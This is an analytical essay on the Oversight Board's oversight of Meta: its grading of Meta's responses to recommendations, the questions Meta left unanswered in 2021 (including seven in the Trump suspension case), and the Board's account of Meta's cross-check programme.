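The data team grades Meta's replies on whether they address the whole recommendation, promise specific action and give a timetable. At first a reply needed two of these to count as "comprehensive", but by the time of *Burden of Proof* it needed all three. The team then judges separately whether Meta has carried out the recommendation. If Meta reports that it has finished but provides no proof, the recommendation goes into a separate category and does not count as implemented.

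By December 2023 the team had confirmed full or partial implementation of 27% of the Board's 242 recommendations. Meta claimed that it had carried out another 19% or was already doing the work, but did not prove it. By August 2025 the confirmed share was 34% of 317 recommendations. Changes to published rules are the easiest to confirm because anyone can read them. Confirming changes to enforcement usually requires internal data, which Meta may hesitate to share for privacy or security reasons, or may not collect at all.

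The team also tries to find out whether a change affected users, which is much harder. Shiffman and colleagues acknowledge that linking a shift in Meta's enforcement figures to one recommendation would require controlling for other influences that the Board cannot see.

### A 19.5% rise

The data team tested the effect of the "shaheed" recommendation using the Meta Content Library, Meta's research tool for searching public posts. It collected 31,498 posts and compared the period from March to August 2024, before the new rule, with the period from October 2024 to April 2025, after it. Among posts with more than 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word rose by 19.5%.

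The Board published the percentage but not the daily numbers. If the 31,498 posts cover both periods in full, the number of widely viewed posts rose from about 72 a day to about 86. A rise would be expected if Meta was removing fewer posts. The Board did this analysis itself, with a tool it had only previewed in late 2023, whereas for the opinion it had paid outside researchers to analyse posts.

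But a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the new rule caused the rise, which could easily have come from the news. Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in late September 2024 and the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar in October, just as the second period was beginning. Their deaths would have prompted many posts using the word under any rule, though Meta might have removed more of them under the old one. Hamas's political leader, Ismail Haniyeh, was killed during the first period, on 31 July, but only a month before it ended.

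Meta also relaxed several of its other content rules in January 2025, in the middle of the second period. A change in how it ranks posts could have pushed more posts containing the word past 50,000 views, even if people didn't use it more often. The count also includes every use of "shaheed", while the new rule directly changed how Meta treats posts about people on its list.

The team could have strengthened the comparison by tracking other Arabic words that people use to report deaths in war but that Meta had never banned. The news would be the more likely explanation if those words had also become about 20% more common, but if their use had stayed level, the case that the new rule caused the increase in "shaheed" would be much stronger. The Board has published no such comparison.

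In its annual report, the Oversight Board wrote only that the increase came "following implementation", though it put the figure in a section on the effects of its recommendations. In August 2025, Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* went further and presented the figure as the Board's independent evaluation of the policy's "impact on free expression". The Board did carry out the evaluation independently, but it used data that Meta chose to make available. The library left out posts that Meta had taken down, so the team could not count how many removals the new rule had prevented.

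## Questions to Meta in 2021: 313 asked, 19 unanswered

The Board's staff have to ask Meta to find out what it removed, why a reviewer removed it or how often reviewers make mistakes. For the 20 decisions it published in 2021, the Board sent Meta 313 written questions. Meta answered 270, partly answered 24 and did not answer 19. The Board later described each of the 19 unanswered questions and reported Meta's reason for not answering, so outsiders can see how the company used its right to refuse.

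### What Meta must hand over

The Oversight Board may request information "reasonably required for board deliberations" under its Charter of February 2023 (Oversight Board, 2023). Meta must provide what the Board reasonably requires to make a decision, within legal and privacy limits.

The Oversight Board's June 2025 Bylaws make part of that duty automatic. In every case Meta must supply a copy of the post, where it appeared, basic information about the person who posted or reported it, the history of the case, and the rule and reasoning behind Meta's decision. The Board has to request anything else, such as how many people saw the post, how users reported it, what Meta's internal policies say, or examples of similar posts. The wording for these extras is weaker, because Meta "may provide" them. It may also decline if it determines that the information:

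- is not reasonably required for a decision "in accordance with the intent of the charter";
- is not technically feasible to provide;
- falls under lawyer–client privilege, which keeps a client's dealings with its lawyers confidential;
- cannot or should not go to the Board because of legal, privacy, safety or data-protection "restrictions or concerns".

The word "concerns" makes the last ground very broad, because outsiders can't look up a privacy concern the way they can look up a privacy law to check whether it forbids disclosure.

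This clause predates the 2025 Bylaws and appears almost word for word in the Oversight Board's Bylaws of October 2022. Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, had already told users in *A Privacy-Protected Way to Refer Cases to the Oversight Board* (2020) that it would review the Board's requests "on a case-by-case basis". The Board almost certainly worked under the same rule in 2021.

### Meta judges its own refusals

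Meta decides whether a ground for refusal applies, since the test in the Bylaws is what "Meta determines". The Board could argue that the Charter overrides the Bylaws, and that under the Charter Meta "will provide" any information a decision reasonably requires, whatever Meta has determined. That reading is reasonable, but the Charter names nobody to rule on it. Another clause of the Charter also helps Meta, by limiting its support for the Board to requests that are feasible and consistent with "a reasonable allocation of Meta's resources".

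The Board has no formal remedy if it thinks a refusal is wrong. The Charter gives it only the powers expressly listed, which include requesting information but not compelling Meta to provide it. A court, by contrast, can order a company to produce documents and punish it for disobeying. The law article *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* describes the Board as having "a complete lack of formal legal authority", which fits its dealings with Meta over information.

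Under this clause, Meta does not have to explain why it refuses a question, although it gave some reason for all 19 refusals in 2021. When Meta declares a whole case ineligible for review, however, the 2025 Bylaws require it to tell the Board promptly which criterion applies and why. The 2022 version did not include this requirement.

The Board can respond informally by repeating the question, looking for the information elsewhere, or publishing the refusal. A panel could also count the missing answer against Meta in its ruling, for example by restoring a post because Meta has not shown that removing it was necessary. But this would do little to make Meta disclose an error rate or a count of removals, because the ruling on a single post rarely depends on such figures. These figures matter more for the Board's recommendations, which Meta can reject.

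The Members cannot strengthen their right to information by their own vote. The clause is in the article of the Bylaws that Meta may amend, after consulting the Board and with the consent of the individual managers. If an amendment would remove an authority the Board already has, two-thirds of the Members must also agree, so the Members can probably stop Meta from weakening the clause.

The purpose of the questions can cause disagreement. In its first annual report, the Oversight Board said it asks them to help decide cases and "to push Meta to be as transparent as possible", but the Bylaws entitle it only to information its decisions require. If the staff ask a question mainly to give researchers new information about Meta, the company can fairly refuse it as unnecessary for the case. The Board's best reply is that its decisions may include recommendations, so the Board needs to understand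 the system it wants to change as well as the post in dispute.

### The deadlines

Meta answered some of the Board's early questions late. The two sides then agreed on a tiered system in which Meta's deadline depends on how many questions the Board asks. The annual report mentions this system but doesn't give the number of days in each tier. Presumably Meta gets more time when the Board asks more questions.

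The deadlines mattered because each case had a 90-day limit. According to the Oversight Board's *Q3 transparency report*, the six decisions published between July and September 2021 took 87 days on average, and three took exactly 90. A late answer, or a long list of questions with a late deadline, left less time for a follow-up question.

The staff asked more questions per decision as the year went on, averaging 14 in the first half, 17 in the third quarter and 18 in the fourth. The three fourth-quarter decisions exceeded the time limit, taking 99, 99 and 104 days. The Oversight Board attributed the delays to holidays at both Meta and the Board, and to translation problems in one case, rather than to late answers.

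### How the numbers add up

The annual report gives totals for the year and quarterly answer rates of 88%, 81%, 86% and 94%. According to the Oversight Board's *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*, Meta answered 130 of 156 questions in the first half of the year, partly answered 12 and declined to answer 14. Subtracting these figures and those for the fourth quarter from the annual totals leaves 103 questions for the third quarter, of which Meta answered 89, partly answered nine and did not answer five. The Board's report for that quarter gives the same figures.

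| Decisions published | Number of decisions | Questions | Answered | Partly answered | Not answered | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2021 | 11 | 156 | 130 | 12 | 14 | 83% |
| July–September 2021 | 6 | 103 | 89 | 9 | 5 | 86% |
| October–December 2021 | 3 | 54 | 51 | 3 | 0 | 94% |
| Whole year | 20 | 313 | 270 | 24 | 19 | 86% |

Meta's answer rate was low in the second quarter because it refused seven questions in the case about its suspension of Donald Trump, which the Board decided in May. The quarterly rates imply that about two-thirds of the 156 questions in the first half of the year belonged to the second quarter, so if Meta had answered the seven Trump questions, its rate for that quarter would have been about 88%, the same as in the first.

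The Board called the rise to 94% "encouraging". It may have been a real improvement, but three decisions are too few to show one. In the third quarter alone, the rate for individual cases ranged from 73% to 100%. Over the whole year, 12 of the 20 decisions involved no unanswered questions. If those 12 had been scattered at random through the year, there would have been about a one in five chance that they included all of the last three decisions.

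### Meta's reasons

The Board listed the 19 unanswered questions by case, but the table sorts them by Meta's reason for not answering. This classification is the author's own, and neither the Board nor Meta has endorsed it.

| Meta's reason | Questions | What the Board wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| The user's history was irrelevant | 4 | Whether a user or group had broken the rules before, or why Meta had removed an earlier post |
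| Meta had no record | 3 | Translations of comments, the words that triggered a removal, and a moderator's reasoning |
| Not technically feasible | 3 | How many posts Meta had wrongly removed, how it had treated posts about one man, and how common three offensive terms were |
| Not reasonably required | 1 | How many violations lead to restrictions on an account |
| The Bylaws, with no specific ground reported | 1 | Whether a policy team in South Africa included South Africans |
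| Several grounds together | 7 | Various matters in the Trump case |

Some of these refusals could be classified differently. When Meta called a user's history irrelevant, it was in effect arguing that the Board did not reasonably require it, so those four refusals could be grouped with the one about account restrictions. The three questions about missing records could also count as technically infeasible. In the Trump case, the Board's summary joins all the grounds in the Bylaws with "and/or", so outsiders cannot tell which reason applied to which question.

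Outside the Trump case, Meta mostly justified its refusals by arguing that the Board did not need the information or that the company could not produce it. It is not reported to have expressly cited privacy, safety or lawyer–client privilege for any of these refusals, though outsiders might find those grounds easiest to accept.

The four refusals about users' histories came in cases about Muslims in Myanmar, Armenians in Azerbaijan, a Nazi quote and a protest in India against France. Meta had a fair point, because the Board had to decide whether a particular post broke the rules, and a user's clean record doesn't make a post less hateful. Knowing about past offences might also prejudice a panel against a user whose latest post was harmless.

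But a user's history can help show what an ambiguous post means. Someone who quotes a Nazi to criticise a politician may use the same words as someone who admires the Nazis, and earlier posts may help tell them apart. The Board also asked about the groups where two of the posts appeared. Earlier violations in those groups might have shown how other members would understand the posts. Meta's argument is much stronger for a post with an obvious meaning than for one whose meaning depends on context.

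All four of these refusals came in the first half of the year. The published figures do not show whether Meta later started answering such questions or the Board stopped asking them. Either change would have raised the answer rate, but only the first would have made Meta more open.

Two of the three questions about missing records exposed a weakness in how Meta reviewed content. In a case from India, the Board asked which words in a Punjabi post about the RSS, a Hindu nationalist organisation, had led Meta to remove it under its policy on dangerous organisations. Meta accepted that the removal was a mistake but could not identify which words had caused it, which makes it hard to train reviewers to avoid the same mistake.

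The missing translations mattered less. The Board had asked for English versions of the comments on the Myanmar post, and Meta had none. The Charter allows the Board to use translation services, so it could have had the comments translated if it could obtain them. It could not replace a missing record of a moderator's reasoning.

In the same case from India, Meta refused to answer questions about account restrictions. The Board asked how many "strikes", or recorded violations, a user could collect before Meta restricted the account, and how many violations of this particular policy would lead to a restriction. Meta replied that the Board did not reasonably require the information. That is defensible if the only issue was whether to restore the post, but to assess the harm of a mistaken removal, the Board needed to know whether the mistake had also brought the user closer to losing the account.

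The Board made "no claim" about whether Meta had good reason for any of its refusals, so the 19 is not a count of improper refusals. This was sensible for a statistical summary, because the staff could not inspect Meta's systems to check what was feasible. The reports for the first half of the year had said that Meta "declined to answer" 14 questions, whereas the annual report used the more neutral "did not answer". The later wording better fits the cases of missing records, because Meta did not have those records to provide.

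Thirteen of the 19 unanswered questions arose from cases under Meta's policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, which later led to the opinion on "shaheed". Seven of the 13 came from the Trump case, and without it the policy accounts for six of the remaining 12. The total is therefore only limited evidence that Meta was especially secretive about the policy, though Meta's confidential list gives some reason to think it was.

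### The lost rule in the Öcalan case

Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), has been in prison in Turkey since 1999. Meta treated him as a dangerous individual. In 2021 the Board took up Meta's removal of an Instagram post about his isolation in prison. Meta then disclosed that it had found an exception in its policy that allowed people to discuss the conditions in which such prisoners are held. It had lost the exception for three years, and its reviewers did not apply it in that time.

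Meta had restored the post before the July 2021 ruling, so the larger issue was how many other people it had wrongly silenced. The Board asked Meta 19 questions about the case. Meta answered 15, partly answered one and left three unanswered.

The Board had asked how many posts Meta had wrongly removed while the exception was missing, and how much content mentioning Öcalan it had removed or left up over the previous five years. Meta replied that determining either number was not technically feasible. It also could not explain in detail why its moderators had taken the post for a call to support Öcalan and the PKK, because it did not require reviewers handling large volumes of content to write down their reasons.

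Meta's claim about feasibility is plausible for an exact count. Its staff would have had to find every removed post that mentioned a prisoner on the list, assuming Meta still stored it, and judge whether the exception applied. A rough estimate would have taken far less work. If Meta still held even a few months of removed posts, its staff could have reviewed a random sample and reported the share they would now restore.

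What Meta can count also seems to depend on how hard it tries. Its analysis of removals for "shaheed" was easier in some ways, since it covered only two months and a word for which Meta had a specific rule, but it suggests that the company could study removals linked to a word if it chose to. When Meta says an answer is "not technically feasible", it may sometimes mean that the answer would take more time than it wants to spend. The Board can't tell, because it has no access to the systems it would need to check.

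The Board was more critical in this ruling than in its annual summary. It feared there might have been "a significant number of removals that should not have happened", and said Meta had failed to respect users' right to a remedy. It made 12 recommendations, nearly half of its total for that quarter. Meta said it had restored the lost guidance, which should help people who post about the subject in future. Without a count, neither the Board nor the public could know how many earlier users should have had their posts put back.

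### Two unanswered questions about South Africa

In September 2021 the Board upheld Meta's removal of a Facebook post containing slurs used in South Africa. It had asked Meta 15 questions. The company answered 11, partly answered two and did not answer two. The 73% answer rate was the lowest of any case that quarter.

In one of the unanswered questions, the Board asked how common three offensive terms in the post were on the platform. Meta said that providing the figures was not technically feasible. The figures would have helped the Board judge the scale of the problem, but the Board did not need them to understand how offensive the terms were. Public comments explained the terms' local meaning, and the Board concluded that one was particularly hateful in South Africa.

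The other question was whether Meta's public policy team in South Africa included people from the country. A yes or no would have been enough, but Meta declined to answer, citing the Bylaws. The Board did not report which ground in the Bylaws Meta relied on. If the team was very small, Meta may have worried about revealing the nationality of individual employees. Otherwise, it is hard to see what harm an answer would have done. The Board had good reason to ask, because people who grew up hearing a slur can often judge it better than people who read about it in a briefing.

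### What 86% leaves out

An answer rate gives every question the same weight. In the Öcalan case, a question about how many posts Meta had wrongly removed over three years counted the same as one about a minor detail of the appeal. If the staff had added ten easy questions and Meta had answered them all, Meta's rate would have risen from 79% to 86%, the average for the year, but the Board would still not have learned how many people the mistake had affected.

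The rate also depends on how the staff divide their questions. They combined the two requests about account restrictions in the Indian case into one question, so Meta's refusal counted once. If they had asked separately, 20 questions would have gone unanswered instead of 19. This hardly changes the annual rate, but it could noticeably change the rate for a case with only eight questions, as two third-quarter decisions had.

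Partial answers create a bigger problem because they outnumber refusals. Meta's answer rate for 2021 is 94% if they count as answers and 86% if they don't. The annual report explains every refusal but does not list the 24 partial answers or identify what Meta left out of them, so readers can't tell whether the missing information was trivial or essential to the Board. The glossaries in the Board's transparency reports for 2021 do not define a full answer either, so outsiders have to trust the staff's judgment about which answers were full and which were partial.

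Even a full answer may be of little use, as with Meta's replies about accuracy for the "shaheed" opinion. If a company truthfully explains that it measures something other than what was asked about, the staff may reasonably count the question as answered.

The answer rate can also make Meta look less helpful than it was. When Meta told the Board that its reviewers did not record their reasons, the question counted as unanswered, even though the reply revealed something important about how Meta worked. The count of written questions also leaves out the briefings Meta gave the Board about its rules.

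None of the categories measures whether an answer was true. The staff can compare Meta's answers with its earlier ones, with public comments or with outside research, but they cannot normally search its internal records, so a false answer would count as an answer until somebody found evidence against it. The Board had reason to worry about this in October 2021, when it complained that Facebook had given it incomplete information about cross-check. Although it calculated in the same set of reports that the company had answered 83% of its questions, the Board still judged that Facebook was "falling short and must urgently improve" on transparency, as quoted in *Facebook's Oversight Board reprimands the company over lack of transparency* (Sharma, 2021).

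Much of the information in Meta's answers also stays private, so a question can count as answered even if the public learns nothing from the answer. The Board includes some details in its decisions, but the Charter bars Members from publishing Meta's confidential information unless Meta and the Board have agreed.

The rate also leaves out questions that nobody asked. Before Meta found the lost exception in the Öcalan case, the Board's staff had no reason to ask what had happened to it. The Board knew that the cross-check programme existed, but by its own account "never directly asked" how large it was. To ask good questions, the staff need to know roughly where to look, and Meta's employees usually know this better than they do.

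After the dispute over cross-check, Facebook agreed to volunteer information about the wider context of a case, and the Board said it would report on whether the company kept this promise. This should make the Board less dependent on asking exactly the right question. But Meta still decides which context is relevant, and the Board may learn of an omission only from a journalist or a former employee.

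## The Trump suspension, 2021: seven questions Meta declined

More than a third of the questions Meta left unanswered in 2021 concerned its suspension of Donald Trump. On 6 January 2021, while a mob was inside the US Capitol, Trump posted a video and then a written statement on Facebook. He told the rioters to go home, but also repeated his false claim of a stolen election and told them "We love you." Meta removed both posts for praising people engaged in violence and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block indefinitely. Two weeks later it asked the Board whether this had been right, and invited advice on suspending political leaders. The Oversight Board's *Former President Trump’s suspension*, published on 5 May, upheld the suspension but rejected its indefinite length, because Meta's rules provided for no such penalty. The Board gave Meta six months to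 set a proper one.

### Forty-six questions

The Board sent Meta 46 questions, about three times its average for the year. Meta answered 37 in full (80%), answered two in part and declined seven.

Meta told the Board that reviewers or software had initially marked 20 posts from Trump's accounts as breaking the rules, but that it later decided they did not. Meta had removed five other posts from his Facebook page before 6 January, yet the page had received only one strike, for a post about COVID-19 in August 2020. Meta did not explain why the other removals had brought no strikes. Its answer about strikes may have been one of the two partial answers, which the Board never identified.

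Meta also wrongly told the Board that it had never applied its newsworthiness allowance to Trump's accounts. The allowance lets a post that breaks the rules stay up if its public interest outweighs the risk of harm. A month after the ruling, Facebook (2021) admitted that it had used the allowance in 2019 for a video of a rally at which Trump mocked a man's weight. Its staff found the mistake while compiling past uses of the allowance in response to the Board's recommendations. The error was minor and would not have changed the ruling. But the Board had already repeated the false statement in its decision, and readers could see that seven answers were missing but could not tell that this one was wrong.

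### What Meta would not answer

The Board did not number or quote the seven questions. It described them under six subjects, so at least one subject must have covered more than one question. Matching Meta's reasons for refusing to particular questions takes some guesswork, because the Board reported the reasons together. They ranged from relevance to lawyer–client privilege.

The Board asked how Facebook's features, including News Feed (the ranked stream of posts shown to each user), had affected the visibility of Trump's content. Meta could fairly have said that it couldn't answer precisely, because that would require estimating how many people would have seen the posts under a different ranking system. Simpler figures, such as the share of views from people who did not follow him, would still have helped.

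**Research on those design choices.** The Board also asked whether Meta had studied, or planned to study, the same features in relation to 6 January. Infeasibility is a poor excuse for not answering, since a company can find out what its own researchers have done. Legal privilege is a more plausible reason if lawyers had commissioned the work. Meta had done some relevant research. *Facebook says elected officials should investigate its role in January 6* (Hendrix, 2021) refers to an internal review, first revealed by BuzzFeed, in which the company acknowledged that many insurrectionists had been active on Facebook. Meta had produced the review before the Board ruled, according to Election Law Blog's *Facebook’s Investigation of its Role Leading Up to Jan. 6*. Meta could perhaps have truthfully answered that it had studied only what people posted, not how News Feed ranked it, but it declined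 to answer.

**Rule-breaking by his followers.** Data on rule-breaking content from Trump's followers could have shown whether his posts encouraged others to break the rules. His Facebook page had at least 35 million followers, so collecting the data would have taken work. Privacy is a weaker objection, because Meta could have given totals without identifying anyone.

**Other politicians.** The Board asked about Meta's suspension of other political figures and its removal of other content, presumably to check whether the company had treated Trump consistently. Meta had asked for advice on suspending political leaders, so it would have struggled to call this question irrelevant. Some precedents were already public. Just Security's *A Deeper Dive*, for example, mentioned Meta's block on Myanmar's military after the coup there.

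The Board also asked whether politicians or their staff had contacted Meta about the suspension, and Meta declined to answer. The Board later recommended that Meta shield the people who judge politicians' posts from political interference, but it did not know whether anyone had tried to interfere in this case. Legal privilege would normally protect any advice Meta's lawyers gave about a call from a senator's office, but not the fact that the office had called.

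The Board's last question was whether suspending or deleting an account affects advertisers' ability to target its followers. If deletion would have cost Meta advertising revenue, the company had a financial reason to prefer suspension. Meta almost certainly knew the answer, but its case for calling the information unnecessary was stronger here than for the other questions, because the Board could assess the posts and the penalty without it.

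### What the Board could judge

Human rights standards required the suspension to be the least intrusive way to prevent harm. The Board wrote that Meta's refusal to discuss its design and internal research made it "difficult" to tell whether earlier, milder measures might have been enough. For example, if Meta had shown Trump's claims of fraud to fewer people in November and December, it might not have needed to suspend him in January.

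The Board still found the suspension necessary. This was consistent, because by the afternoon of 6 January the violence was under way and it was too late for earlier measures. To assess the danger, the Board used six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, guidance on incitement that experts developed with UN support. The factors are the context, the speaker's status, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and how imminent the harm is. The Board could assess most of these from public information. For reach, it relied on Trump's follower counts and the way news media and prominent supporters spread his posts. Follower counts do not show how many people saw a post, or how many saw it because News Feed promoted it.

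The Board could reject an indefinite penalty without the missing answers because Meta's rules did not mention one. It noted that Meta had provided no information about any earlier indefinite suspension.

The refusals therefore did Meta very little harm in the ruling itself. In *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts*, Clegg (2021) welcomed the Board's recognition that the circumstances justified an exceptional measure. Holding Meta's refusal to discuss News Feed against it would have meant restoring the account of a man who had praised rioters.

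The Board concluded that Trump had "created an environment where a serious risk of violence was possible". It made no finding on how far Meta's own systems had helped to create that environment.

### The review that Meta left to others

The Board instead recommended that Meta conduct a "comprehensive review" of its potential contribution to the narrative of electoral fraud and to the tensions that led to the violence. The review was to be an "open reflection" on Meta's design and policy choices, followed by a plan to act on the findings. It would cover much of what Meta had refused to discuss, but the Board was relying on Meta to do it voluntarily.

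Meta replied on 4 June. It cut the penalty to two years from 7 January 2021 and committed to fully implementing 15 of the recommendations, which it counted as 19. It marked the review as "implementing in part", but Hendrix reported that Meta would not launch any new investigation into its role. Meta argued that independent researchers and elected officials were better placed to conduct an objective review.

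This argument has some merit, since few people would have trusted a company's judgment of its own part in a riot. But Congress had no such inquiry ready. As Hendrix noted, a proposal for one had passed the House of Representatives and failed in the Senate, and it was unclear what the House would do next.

The academic research was more substantial. Meta was already working with nearly 20 outside academics on the role of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election, including the effects of ranking systems. It promised not to restrict what they published and extended the data collection to the end of February 2021. Their work could address part of the Board's question about reach, but it was much less suited to explaining why Meta's staff had chosen a particular design, what warnings they had received or which alternatives they had rejected. Explaining those decisions would have required reading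 internal documents and interviewing the people involved.

On the day Meta replied, the Oversight Board said it was "encouraged" that the company was adopting many of its recommendations, and that it was still assessing the response. The Board later rated Meta's reply on the review "not comprehensive" in its first annual report. This was the lowest grade, for replies that met none of the data team's three criteria. Meta's replies to five of the 18 recommendations that the Board counted in the case received it.

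Meta does not appear to have published the review. When it updated its page *Case on former President Trump’s suspension from Facebook* in June 2023, the page still carried the 2021 reply and had no link to a report on the review's findings. The internal review that BuzzFeed revealed did not meet the Board's request, which was for Meta to examine its choices openly.

### Did questions about design belong in the case?

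Meta had a respectable argument for declining the questions. It had referred the suspension of one user, and the Board's main job was to review decisions about content, not to audit News Feed. The Board upheld the suspension without the answers, which suggests that it did not strictly need them. A proper study of the platform's part in the riot would also have taken a specialist team a long time, and the Board had little more than three months between the referral and its decision. Meta may also have worried about lawsuits.

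But Meta had itself brought Trump's earlier use of the platform into the case by telling the Board that his repeated attempts to undermine confidence in the election were "an extraordinary abuse of the platform". If his posts in the months before January helped to justify the suspension, it mattered what Meta's systems had done with those posts. Meta had also asked for advice on suspending political leaders. To give good advice, the Board needed to know whether showing a leader's posts to fewer people could make a suspension unnecessary.

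Just Security considered the review the most important of the Board's recommendations, and argued persuasively that rulings on individual posts cannot fix problems in a platform's design. The Board could decide whether to uphold the suspension without knowing how News Feed worked, but it could not advise Meta on how to avoid needing another suspension. The questions about reach and research were the most important of the 46 for that purpose. Meta could have answered the research question with a yes or no and a short description, even if it had good reason to withhold the research itself.

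### What publishing the refusals achieved

The refusals drew attention immediately. Morrow's *Facebook declined to answer some of its own oversight board's questions* quoted the reporter Craig Silverman, who mocked Facebook for creating and funding a board and then refusing to answer it. The Independent's *These are the questions Facebook refused to answer about Donald Trump’s ban* and Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Oversight Board punts ultimate Trump decision back to Facebook* both quoted from the Board's list. Good Authority's *Yes, Facebook’s oversight board upheld Trump’s suspension. But here’s the bigger issue* pointed out how much the exchange differed from court practice.

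The recommendation for a review also gave critics something specific to demand. Election Law Blog described it as a focal point for public pressure, including from Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel who had advised Joe Biden's campaign. Bauer called on Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to make an unequivocal commitment.

Meta is not known to have answered any of the seven questions, and the Board's annual report, published in 2022, still listed them all as unanswered. After the ruling, Meta responded to recommendations by explaining its strike system, ending its presumption that politicians' posts were newsworthy, and later adopting a protocol for crises. These changes did not supply the information it had withheld. No law or regulation is known to have resulted from the refusals.

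Publishing the questions Meta declined made it easier to check the company's conduct against other evidence. From BuzzFeed's report alone, readers would have learned only that Meta had conducted an internal review. The Board's list, which would otherwise have been private, showed them that Meta had refused to say whether it had researched the effects of its design on 6 January, even though it had already examined other aspects of its role by the time the Board ruled.

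## Cross-check, 2021–2022: a programme Meta did not fully describe

The Trump ruling identified the seven questions Meta had declined to answer, but readers could not tell how much Meta had left out of its answer about a programme called cross-check. Since 2013 Meta had kept lists of users, many of them famous or powerful, whose posts it would review again before removing. The Board learned the scale of the programme from a newspaper four months after its ruling.

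### What Meta told the Board

When Meta referred Trump's suspension to the Board in January 2021, it did not mention cross-check in the referral or the first case file. Yet Meta was asking the Board for advice on suspending political leaders, and the Board now believes cross-check covered many of them. The programme came up only because the Board asked whether Meta had moderated Trump's page and account in the ordinary way.

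According to the Oversight Board's *transparency reports Q4 2020, Q1 & Q2 2021*, Meta replied that it used cross-check for some "high profile" accounts, to "minimize the risk of errors in enforcement". It linked to an article it had published in 2018 after an earlier leak. Its answer was consistent with that article, so the Board learned little that was not already public.

In its May ruling, the Board recommended that Meta explain how cross-check worked, including how it chose accounts, and report how often cross-check decisions were wrong compared with ordinary ones. Meta said in June that it was "implementing fully" the first recommendation. It published a short explanation that gave no criteria for choosing accounts and referred to "high-visibility content", which suggested that Meta selected individual posts for their reach.

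Meta rejected the second recommendation. It said it had no system for comparing error rates, because it had not designed its accuracy checks for "the small number of decisions" that went through cross-check.

### The leak and the Board's finding

In mid-September 2021 Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal, using internal documents from former Meta employee Frances Haugen, reported that cross-check had "exempted high-profile users from some or all" of the rules (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta’s Cross-Check Program*). The programme had grown to at least 5.8 million users in 2020. An internal review from 2019, quoted in The Verge Today's *Facebook moderation scandal xcheck cross check* (2022), called the favouritism "not publicly defensible" and stated, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

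On 21 September, the Oversight Board's co-chairs thanked the journalists in *To Treat Users Fairly, Facebook Must Commit to Transparency* and said they were examining whether Meta had been open with the Board. Meta briefed the Board the next day. On 28 September, Meta announced in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that it would ask the Board for a policy advisory opinion.

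The Board accepted the request on 21 October and reported the same day that the Meta team responsible for informing it had "not been fully forthcoming". It said the team had sometimes left out relevant information and at other times given incomplete information. The Board's co-chairs called the omission from the Trump referral "not acceptable".

Descriptions of the programme's size changed a great deal in five months:

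| Date | Who described it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2021 | Meta, answering the Board's question | "Some" high-profile accounts |
| June 2021 | Meta, replying to a recommendation | A "small number of decisions" |
| September 2021 | Wall Street Journal, from leaked documents | At least 5.8 million users in 2020 |
| September 2021 | Meta, briefing the Board | Under 10,000 reviews a day |
| October 2021 | Meta, requesting an opinion | About 550,000 users and entities, with several thousand reviews a day |

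The last row comes from Facebook's *Policy Advisory Opinion Request* (2021). Its figure of 550,000 is consistent with the 5.8 million because the two describe different dates, and Meta had changed the system in between. The later figure, 550,000, also covers only users on the lists that guaranteed extra review.

Meta admitted in its briefing that it should not have used the phrase "small number of decisions". It explained that the number seemed small to teams handling millions of decisions a day. Meta later told the Board that it made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, so 10,000 reviews a day would be 0.01% of them. But that could still mean more than three million reviews a year, many of them covering posts with very large audiences.

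Haugen reportedly said that Meta had "lied" to the Board "repeatedly". The Board's finding was milder, describing omissions and incomplete information. Meta could defend its answer in the Trump case as literally true, because even 5.8 million users are only "some" of the billions of accounts on its platforms.

### How cross-check worked

The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published on 6 December 2022, contains the fullest public account of the system. When Meta's software or a reviewer decides that an ordinary user's post breaks the rules, Meta normally removes it. If the user is on a cross-check list, the post stays up and goes through further reviews:

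1. A regional team that knows the local language and context reviews the post.
2. If that team agrees that the post breaks the rules, the Early Response Team reviews it. This team can apply exceptions that most reviewers cannot, such as the newsworthiness allowance.
3. The Early Response Team may consult Meta's policy, communications and legal staff.
4. In rare cases, the company's senior leaders decide.

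If any reviewer finds the post acceptable, the process ends and the post stays. Nobody can remove it before the Early Response Team has seen it. This protects harmless posts from mistaken removal, but also makes harmful ones more likely to stay up. If the regional team and the Early Response Team each recognised nine in ten real violations, and their mistakes were independent, about one in five posts that broke the rules would stay up for good.

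The other posts stayed up while they waited for a decision. Meta aimed for the regional team to finish within 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity, but the average time to a final decision was more than five days. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Meta acknowledged that people mostly see posts while they are new, so a late removal prevented little of the harm.

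The averages are hard to reconcile. The United States and Canada produced 42% of the posts reviewed this way. If nearly all of those were American and averaged 12 days, they would bring the overall average to about five days even if Meta had decided every other post instantly. Either the figures cover different periods or the real average was well above five days.

In late 2021 Meta began adding a second kind of review, open to every user. Software ranked posts that Meta was about to remove and sent those most likely to be mistakes to human reviewers. But reviewers had to review listed users' posts first, and if they did not reach an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta removed it without review. Of the ordinary users' posts they did reach, reviewers found that about 70% to 80% broke no rule. The proportion may have been lower among the posts they never reached, since the software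 ranked those as less urgent, but Meta was probably removing many that broke no rule.

Outside both kinds of review, Meta had "technical corrections", which automatically blocked particular penalties for particular accounts about a thousand times a day. Meta said it mainly used them for spam and impersonation rules. It conceded that different teams had sometimes applied several corrections to one account, which together exempted it from many of the rules.

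Meta had a reasonable case for cross-check. Even with 99% accuracy, it would make a million mistakes a day, and wrongly removing a report from a war zone can matter far more than most other mistakes. But the lists were poorly suited to protecting such posts. One criterion for inclusion was the seniority of the Meta executives who would have to deal with a mistake. Meta had a team to enrol government officials, but no comprehensive system for finding journalists or human rights defenders. The United States and Canada had 20% of listed accounts but 9% of Facebook's monthly users. The Board concluded that the programme appeared "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" than to protect human rights.

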